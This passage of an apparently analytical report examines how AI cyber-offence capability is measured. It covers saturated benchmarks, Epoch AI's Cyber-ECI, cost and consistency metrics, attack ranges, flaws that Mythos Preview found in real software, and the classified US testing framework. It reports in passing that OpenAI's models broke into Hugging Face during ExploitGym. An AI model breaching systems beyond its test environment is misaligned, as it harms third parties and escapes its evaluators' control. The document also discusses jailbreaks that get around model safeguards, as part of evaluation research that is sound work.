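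The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was higher still, at 0.90, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. But the ECI is partly calculated from the same benchmarks, which makes the high correlation less informative.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* supports the same view with principal component analysis, a method that reduces many scores to a few underlying components. The analysis found one large component and a second of borderline significance, which seemed to combine strength at agent tasks with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. Most security benchmarks are agent tasks, so a model strong on the second component might hack better than its general score suggests, but this is only a guess because that component may be noise.

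General indices have practical advantages too. The ECI covered 264 models in September 2026, while ExploitBench started with nine. One pass through ExploitGym costs about $31,000 for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis runs its tests itself, under the same conditions for all models, whereas many CyberGym scores come from companies that tested their own systems.

Broad indices can also swap saturated tests for newer ones. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0. If each task counts as one independent trial, the lead grew from about 0.8 to 1.7 standard errors. Artificial Analysis adopted version 4.0 in September 2026, and in the same update raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%. A company that wants a rough idea of a new model's security skill could reasonably start with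 an index like this.

### Why the correlations say little about the leading models

Epoch AI's four categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, with none specifically for security. Epoch AI also warns that the correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

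A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If two scores have a correlation of r across all models, then in a narrower group it becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the spread of general ability in the narrower group divided by the spread across all models. If the leading models vary a third as much as all models do, a correlation of 0.73 drops to about 0.34, and the general score accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other test. A correlation of 0.90 drops to 0.57. These figures are rough because the formula is for linear correlations and Epoch's are rank correlations, but the correlation clearly falls as the range of ability narrows.

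Small samples are another problem. Epoch AI required each pair of benchmarks to have at least five models in common. With only five, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine.

There seems to be no published study that measures the correlation between general and security scores directly, across a large set of models. A very small comparison is possible with four models that appear both in the Terminal-Bench 3.0 results and in Semgrep's IDOR benchmark:

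| | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | IDOR recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 34.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 5.1% | 16.0% |

The rank correlation is exactly zero. Four models are far too few to show that the two skills are unrelated, since even a perfect match in rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. But someone who chose a scanner by its Terminal-Bench score would pick Sol over Luna, although Luna found more of the IDORs for about a third of the price. The two tests also used different harnesses, which may explain part of the disagreement.

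Knowledge questions are probably even weaker predictors. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, from the robot-security company Alias Robotics, reports that a model's knowledge of security does not imply that it can attack or defend a system. If even security questions predict this ability poorly, a general exam with no security questions is unlikely to predict it well.

### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

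In a June 2026 post, Epoch AI published a Cyber-ECI, which applies the same approach to about fifteen security benchmarks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The post is part of a series that gives its authors' views, not necessarily Epoch AI's (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

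Seven months is a long time in this field. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, tasks would become about 2.8 times as long in 7 months, and the interval of 3 to 13 months corresponds to a factor between 1.6 and 6.8. This conversion only gives a sense of scale, because the Cyber-ECI doesn't measure task length.

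Mythos seems closer to trend on the general index, the ECI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and concludes that the model is "not actually far off trend" on that index. If both the security and general readings are right, a forecast based on general progress would have underestimated the model's security skill by roughly seven months.

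They may not concern the same version of the model, or even the same index. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the much stronger version that selected organisations received in April. The seven-month lead is for the April version. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in security skill.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports a Cyber ECI for the early version but no general one. If Naam used Epoch's public index, his graph presumably shows the April version, and the comparison is fair. But third-party notes on Epoch AI describe a second index, which Anthropic built for internal use from Epoch's code and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its values aren't comparable with the public ones. If Naam used this second index, the contrast between general and security progress is much weaker evidence.

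The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 follow a long-standing trend in security capability and are not an unexpected jump. But AISI reports that both models substantially exceeded its earlier trends, though it is unsure whether this is the start of a faster one. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI had already revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months, so whether a model exceeds the trend depends a great deal on when the trend was estimated.

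AISI's evidence deserves more weight than the Forum's, because the Forum's members have an interest in presenting their models' hacking skills as unsurprising. But AISI's evidence isn't fully independent of the Cyber-ECI, which includes AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles and cyber ranges.

Epoch AI scales each of its domain indices, including the Cyber-ECI, to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. The Cyber-ECI can therefore reveal a sudden jump by one model, but it can't show whether security has improved faster than other skills over several years.

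### What decides the Cyber-ECI at the top

To calculate a domain index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark fixed and looks for the capability C that brings the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. It measures the distance by the sum of squared errors. A benchmark's pull on C then depends on how much its predicted score P changes when C changes:

change in P per point of capability = αP(1 − P)

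Because the errors are squared, a test's influence is roughly proportional to the square of this number. The square is 0.0625α² at a predicted score of 50% and 0.0023α² at 95%, about one twenty-eighth as much. A test that every leading model solves completely therefore has almost no effect on their order.

The index includes fifteen benchmarks, but scores at the top depend mainly on about four. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, and describes Cybench and CyberGym as essentially saturated.

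SCONE-Bench offers weak support even among these four. A perfect score shows only that the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. Epoch AI also lists Mythos Preview's 100% under the 405-contract benchmark, although the score apparently comes from the updated 12-contract version.

The assumed ceilings matter too. Epoch AI scales ExploitGym scores to its estimated ceiling of 65% and reports that its results are "not sensitive to any cap ≥50%". The formula for the ECI makes it possible to see why. The gap in capability between two models on one benchmark equals the gap in their log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), divided by the slope. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120:

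| Assumed ceiling | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.5% | 13.4% | 0.32 |
| 65% | 26.9% | 20.6% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 0.39 |

Both models are far below any plausible ceiling, so changing the assumed ceiling hardly affects the gap between them. But on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.09 with a ceiling of 100% and 0.54 with a ceiling of 85%. That six-fold difference would come from an assumption about faulty tasks.

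ExploitGym is also approaching saturation. GPT-6 Cyber later scored 48.5%, which would be 97% of the maximum if the ceiling were 50%. The sensitivity check was convincing for the June 2026 models but would need to be repeated for the newer ones.

The input scores were also produced and collected in different ways. Most come from one attempt per task, but SCONE-Bench allows 8, OpenAI's flag puzzles 12 and OpenAI's cyber ranges 16. Epoch AI read several values off published charts and couldn't confirm the details of one company's private web test. Comparing models on the same benchmark avoids some of these problems, since the scoring is meant to be the same for every model.

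Other choices may have made Mythos Preview look weaker than it was. It was the first model to complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but the index left this out because AISI hadn't published an average. The index also left out some new Anthropic results on exploit development, partly because nobody knew the maximum achievable score.

Cyber-ECI is narrower than its name suggests. Epoch AI says the index's benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one of them, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can turn flaws into attacks, but much weaker evidence that it can find or patch them. The current version adds 34 security benchmarks to the general pool, which should make the index less dependent on any single test, provided enough of them are not yet saturated.

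### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so governments want to know how long open-weight models take to match the hacking skill of the best closed models. One possible estimate is their lag in months on a general index such as the ECI. Epoch AI cautions that the ECI may understate how far behind open-weight models are, because their developers may optimise more aggressively for benchmarks.

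Security tests give some direct evidence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The leading closed models scored well above Kimi K3.

Kimi K3's score of 32% sets a rough lower limit on its lag behind closed models, though it doesn't measure that lag directly. Mythos Preview, which averaged 60% on the same benchmark, reached its first outside users in early April, so closed models had been above Kimi K3's level for at least three and a half months when the assessment came out. Older closed models may have passed 32% earlier, which would make the lag longer.

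The eight-point improvement between the two open-weight models is less certain. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, and if each were scored pass or fail, the improvement would be about 0.8 standard errors. Partial credit makes the standard error smaller, but the comparison still uses only one benchmark and has a wide confidence interval.

The lag also depends on the kind of work. In the four-model comparison above, the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 16 points below Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but the two had similar recall on IDORs. A general lag estimate would have made GLM 5.2 look like a poor choice for finding IDORs. It could also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier in exploit development than they are.

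An open-weight model that lags in skill may still be the more capable tool for an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards. The assessment tested the closed models with their safeguards turned off, while Kimi K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

### Which instrument for which question?

A buyer can use a general leaderboard to shortlist models for a security task, but shouldn't base the final choice on it. For a scanner, the harness can affect the result as much as the model does, and general leaderboards don't rank security harnesses. The buyer would learn more from a benchmark that tests for the relevant type of flaw, followed by a trial on part of their own code that contains some known flaws.

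A jump on a general index is a good reason to test a model for dangerous security capabilities, but the tests are still worth running without one. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may have a low ECI despite being very capable in their field. This could well be true of a version of a model trained for security work, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber.

| Question | General leaderboard | Specialised panel | Single-family benchmark |
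|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is strongest overall? | Best suited, with many models on one scale | Covers only security | Covers only one kind of flaw |
| Which scanner suits this codebase? | A shortlist at most | Useful if it tests searching in similar software | Best suited if the flaw family and the harness match |
| Has a model gained a dangerous capability? | A prompt for further tests, with a risk of missing specialised models | Best suited if its exploitation tests still have room at the top | Can raise an alarm for one family or target, but can't rule out the others |

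## What evidence remains when scores no longer separate the models?

When every leading model solves a task, evaluators can still compare how the models solved it and what the solutions cost, which can keep an old test useful for a while. Decisions about dangerous capabilities also need evidence from outside fixed tests, such as attacks on simulated networks and flaws found in real software.

### Transcripts of solved tasks

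A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its commands and their output. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, from October 2026, describes a test of whether transcripts of correct solutions can predict how well a model does on harder tasks.

The researchers used past results to simulate saturation. They based their predictions only on correct solutions to tasks that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved. They then compared the predictions with each model's ability on the remaining tasks, as estimated with item response theory. The 16 models came out in late 2025 and early 2026, and all had open weights and visible reasoning. The security tasks came from Cybench and InterCode-CTF.

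Pairwise judging gave the best predictions. A judge, which is itself a language model, reads two correct solutions to the same task and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever solution comes first. If the new model wins w of n comparisons with an older model of known ability θ, then

ℓ = ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1))

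estimated ability = θ + ℓ/k

Here k measures how strongly the judge's choices reflect real differences in ability. The researchers estimate it from comparisons among the older models. Suppose θ is 1.0, k is 1.5 and the new model wins 29 of 40 comparisons. Then ℓ = ln(30/12) ≈ 0.92, and the new model's estimated ability is about 1.6. The final prediction combines many such estimates.

| Average squared error | All four fields | Security |
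|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average ability of the older models | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Simple text features, such as length | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Text embeddings (numerical summaries of a transcript) | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| Judge rates one transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 | 1.48 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the error by a factor of 5.3, both overall and in security. In security, two of the other methods were worse than the baseline, and the rest were little better.

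The baseline is weak, though, because it gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models and so leaves out any progress since then. A forecast that included the usual rate of improvement would have been harder to beat. A squared error of 0.26 also corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5, which is about half the range of the early-2026 models' overall security abilities (1.1 to 2.1). Pairwise judging can probably tell the strongest of these models from the weakest, but not rank the ones in between.

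The advantage shrinks on a more saturated test. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model in the comparison had solved, the error in security rose from 19% to 40% of the baseline.

Much of the useful information in security transcripts was in the reasoning and tool use. On a smaller set of tasks, hiding the reasoning raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75, and hiding the commands and their output raised it to 0.79. In coding, hiding tool use made no difference. The last third of a security transcript was the most informative, perhaps because it shows how directly a model gets from a promising lead to the flag.

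The judges can also miss mistakes. In a published physics example, a judge preferred the solution with an explicit proof but missed an error in it.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, from early 2025. In mathematics, the average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three others. The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, and removing the reasoning text only roughly halved the error. The security data begin in late 2025, so they can't show whether the method would have failed there too. For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they would make a new kind of model look less capable than it is.

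The method is also difficult to use on the strongest hacking models for two reasons. First, their developers usually hide the models' reasoning. Pairwise judging without access to the reasoning beat the baseline for six closed models, but the researchers tried this only in coding. Second, once a model has solved every task, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, no harder tasks remain to check the prediction against.

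Skill at coding seems to predict hacking skill much better than skill at mathematics does, at least for open-weight models. Coding transcripts predicted security ability almost as well as security transcripts did, with an error of about 0.33. Mathematics transcripts had an error of 1.16, not much better than the baseline.

Judging half a year's models cost between $55 and $105. That is cheap enough to be worth doing alongside a new benchmark, but the method is not yet reliable enough to replace one.

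### The cost of a solution

A limit on spending can make a saturated test informative again. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each model three times on each of 39 Cybench puzzles and stopped any attempt that cost more than $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2%, although the older Opus 4.6 had reached 100% in Anthropic's own tests.

| Model | Limit per attempt | Solved | Total cost | Cost per successful attempt |
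|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | $40.66 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $0.34 |

The published figures ($1.16 for GPT-5.5, for instance) are three times as high as those in the last column. Kassianik and colleagues divide the total cost by the number of puzzles solved in an average run, but the total seems to cover all three runs. If Opus 4.8 had spent $94.58 on a single run of 39 puzzles, it would have averaged $2.43 per puzzle, which is above the limit. The comparison between models is the same either way.

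Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash with the lower limit scored practically the same, but Opus cost three times as much.

The cost of additional successes is also informative. For the $0.80 row, Kassianik and colleagues counted any of DeepSeek's completed attempts that had cost more than $0.80 as failures. Raising the limit to $2.10 added about 12 successes for $18.45, or roughly $1.50 each, more than four times the average cost under the $0.80 limit. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 percentage points from the same change, because it had already solved most of its puzzles for less than $0.80. Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points in an earlier run. On these puzzles, a larger budget would therefore help an attacker using Opus much more than one using GPT-5.5.

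Costs depend on prices as well as skill. DeepSeek used its tools about 145 times per attempt, compared with 21 times for GPT-5.5, and cost about the same only because each step was cheap. A price cut would change the cost ranking even if the models stayed the same. The number of steps and the amount of text processed are therefore worth publishing next to the price.

Raising the spending limit helped less with defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues also had agents answer 31 questions about two attacks by searching a company's security logs, using a public exercise from the software company Splunk. Doubling DeepSeek's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with far fewer searches.

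But contamination is a serious concern in that exercise. Given only the questions, without logs or tools, Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9%. Some answers may be easy to guess, but the exercise dates from 2017, so the models have probably seen many of them. Recalling a memorized answer also takes very little compute, so contamination can make a model look efficient as well as skilled.

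### Consistency over repeated attempts

Two models with the same average score can differ in how reliably they solve each task. If both average 90%, one might solve the same 90% of tasks on every run and never solve the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of solving each task.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Solved at least once in three tries | 90% | 99.9% |
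| Solved on all three tries | 90% | 72.9% |

Model B is more dangerous when used by an attacker who can retry, while Model A is better for a defender who runs the agent once on each problem and already knows which problems it can handle.

Kassianik and colleagues ran each puzzle three times but published only the averages, so their results can't show how consistently a model solves the same puzzle. CWE-bench reports both average success and success on every try. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.1% on average, but 52.8% when it must succeed on all four tries.

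Repeated attempts at the same puzzles also make comparisons more precise. Kassianik and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of puzzles from their 39 and recalculated the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each time. The gap was 7.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 15.4. The intervals for each model's score overlap considerably, but the models tend to fail on the same hard puzzles, so comparing them puzzle by puzzle removes much of that shared variation.

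Consistency eventually saturates too. Opus 4.6's 100% on Cybench was an average over 30 tries, so there was practically no inconsistency left to measure. Time and cost can still differ then, as they did between the two Astra models on AISI's Zero Energy network.

### Simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack by itself. Epoch AI describes The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, two ranges that AISI used before Zero Energy. In both, AISI counts the attack steps an agent completes, so an agent that gets halfway receives partial credit. Agents can get further with more tokens (short pieces of text), so Epoch AI used only results from runs with a limit of 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o. Its limit was 10 million, but it had stopped improving well before reaching it.

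A simple model explains why a range can go from unsolved to saturated so quickly. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each succeeds with the same probability, and a failed step ends the attack:

| Success per step | Average share of steps completed | Completes the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1% |
| 90% | 40% | 12% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Real agents can often recover from a failed step, so the figures are only illustrative. But a modest improvement in reliability per step can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does. This may partly explain why Zero Energy went straight from unsolved to saturated between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Partial credit reveals progress earlier, but it can't distinguish two models that both finish.

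Results on ranges also tend to come from few attempts. On Cooling Tower, every model except Mythos Preview failed all ten of its attempts. Ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since a model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

Other tests of complete attacks remained useful for longer. Epoch AI lists June 2026 scores for CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private test of multi-step attacks. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. These scores left a lot of room for improvement, though the highest achievable score is unknown.

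### The length of tasks that models can complete

AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes with 80% reliability, where the length is the time a human expert needs. The usual method is to fit a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. One common form gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

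Here h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and s determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/s)

If h is 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours when s is 1 and 4 hours when s is 2. A published horizon is therefore hard to interpret without its reliability level.

The main attraction of the horizon measure is that it has no fixed maximum, unlike a score, which can't go above 100%.

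Estimating the horizon requires tasks that the model fails. If the model solves every task, any sufficiently long horizon fits the results about equally well, so the estimate is only a lower limit.

Suppose the longest tasks in a set take experts 16 hours and the best model has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The horizon would reach the longest tasks in about nine months at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February 2026, or in 16 months at the 8-month doubling time it estimated in November 2025. A 50% horizon would reach them sooner, so the tasks stay useful for longer under the 80% standard. Extending the set is expensive because someone has to build tasks that take an expert several days and then measure how long experts actually take.

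### Flaws found in real software

A model cannot have memorized security flaws that nobody has found yet. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic searched for such flaws in real software by running many copies of Mythos Preview, each on a different file of a program. A final copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The full search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but that figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

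Human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that most of these reports were serious, but Anthropic sends only the most severe findings to reviewers, so the figures may not hold for the rest. Outsiders could check very little at the time because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For some of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report so that it can later prove it already had the details.

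Epoch AI counted publicly recorded flaws rated High or Critical at 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. The true increase is probably larger, since newly found flaws take time to appear in the records.

The count can't show how much of this came from a better model, because spending rose too. The number of flaws found is roughly

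flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. If the organisations spent three times as much looking for them, the number found per dollar rose by only 20%. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits through Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme, so spending very likely rose a lot. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

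Anthropic's internal test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs partly addresses this problem, because each model got one run per entry point. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five severity tiers, while Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. But a run with Mythos Preview may cost more, crashes are only one kind of flaw, and Anthropic was testing its own models.

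The result on curl, a widely used and heavily audited library for transferring data, was much more modest. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Several AI tools had reportedly scanned the code before, so there may have been little left to find.

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible for curl, but the comparison is between one model and the combined work of several tools, on one unusually clean library, and it can't show how many flaws they all missed. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This supports Epoch AI's view only if the small models also had to search for the flaws, because recognizing a flaw in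 a given piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

Companies that took part in Glasswing were more positive. Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks, and Mozilla compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers. These companies received early access to the model, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so their statements deserve some caution. Mozilla also noted that the model had found no entirely new class of flaw.

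Real discoveries are stronger evidence than benchmark scores that a model can do useful or harmful work, but they are worse for comparing models unless both models get the same code and budget.

### What a safety decision can rest on

A developer deciding how to release a model needs to know whether it has a dangerous capability, and whether it lacks an even more dangerous one. The first is much easier to establish, because a few verified successes show that the capability exists even if nobody knows the exact success rate.

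A score at the ceiling is good evidence that a model can do the benchmark's tasks, provided the grader is sound and the model didn't memorize the answers. It doesn't show how much more the model can do. Mythos Preview's 100% on the 12 newer contracts in SCONE-Bench shows that it can exploit smart contracts, but not how much harder a contract would have to be before the model failed.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill unless the evaluators made a serious effort to help it succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of the Cybench puzzles when Kassianik and colleagues first ran it, because it refused in 106 of 117 attempts. Less than two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it solved 87.2%. Other conditions may also have changed, but the first score clearly did not measure the model's skill. Weak harnesses also lower scores, as Project Naptime showed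 on Meta's overflow tests.

A model can be dangerous even if its true success rate is low. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent tries. An attacker who can make that many tries without getting caught early doesn't need a reliable model.

Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview relied mainly on direct demonstrations. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The second finding, if accurate, matters more for the decision because it means the model could help people who lack the skill to attack such systems themselves. Anthropic therefore released the model first to a limited group of companies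 and open-source developers, to let them fix flaws before similar models became widely available.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how Mythos Preview compares with GPT-5.5 or on whether a benchmark is saturated. But outsiders had to take most of it on trust. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the impression that its model is uniquely powerful, although restricting the release presumably cost it some revenue.

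OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench and ran its own code in 39% of attempts on the newer test of recent V8 flaws. Together, these results are strong evidence that the model can write serious browser exploits. The 39% figure may understate its ability, because some of the flaws may not allow code execution at all.

Neither company's evidence can rule out a more dangerous capability that nobody tested. David Slater of the security company Armadin makes a similar point in The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). He says that current tests cover only the fundamentals, and that the field is "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but there was evidence from a real environment the same month, when OpenAI's models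 broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym.

Release decisions also depend on how well the safeguards work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic planned a shared jailbreak benchmark with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and the benchmark would score how much harm each one makes possible as well as whether the model responds. This seems the right approach, since a jailbreak that yields a textbook explanation matters far less than one that yields a working exploit.

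### The US benchmarking process

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave US federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking skill of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the order as Executive Order 14409 and gives the deadline as 1 August.

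The process must set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models meet it. The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order counts the 30 days from the partners' access, which may come well before a public release, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

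On 3 August, the White House said its voluntary AI testing framework was finished. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, and did not say when companies would start using the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

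Keeping a benchmark secret prevents developers from training on its tasks or tuning their harnesses to them. A threshold test only has to be informative near its threshold, so it doesn't need to rank the leading models. After they have all passed, it can still show whether a cheaper or newer model has reached the same threshold.

The disadvantage of a classified test is that outsiders can't check its tasks. Outside reviews found incorrect passes in CyberGym and faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and there is no reason to expect a classified test to be free of such faults. These faults matter most near the threshold, where a few faulty tasks could decide whether a model is covered. Refusals and weak harnesses could also make a dangerous model look safe, and the public can't tell whether the government's testers allow for them.

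Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the secrecy conceals less than critics fear, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new capabilities. That would be a reasonable purpose, but a much weaker one than deciding which models are safe to release.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers a review before release reasonable but objects to the lack of published rules. She points to export controls, under which the government published limits such as the key length of encryption software but kept its assessment methods secret. The government could similarly publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the test tasks classified. This seems a sensible compromise, though hacking skill is much harder to define than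 key length, and a published threshold would need regular revision as ordinary models reached it.

The government made decisions before the benchmark was ready. De Mooy writes that in the eight weeks after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Without published criteria, it is impossible to tell what part test results played in either case.

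Federal agencies then faced a lawsuit over the framework, amid allegations that the Trump administration could be using it to hide AI manipulation and corruption, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy was among the critics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October analysis of the order, argues for verifiable evidence in place of trust in institutions. For a classified benchmark, the government could provide such evidence without revealing the tasks, for example by letting independent reviewers with security clearance check a sample of them and publish the error rate.
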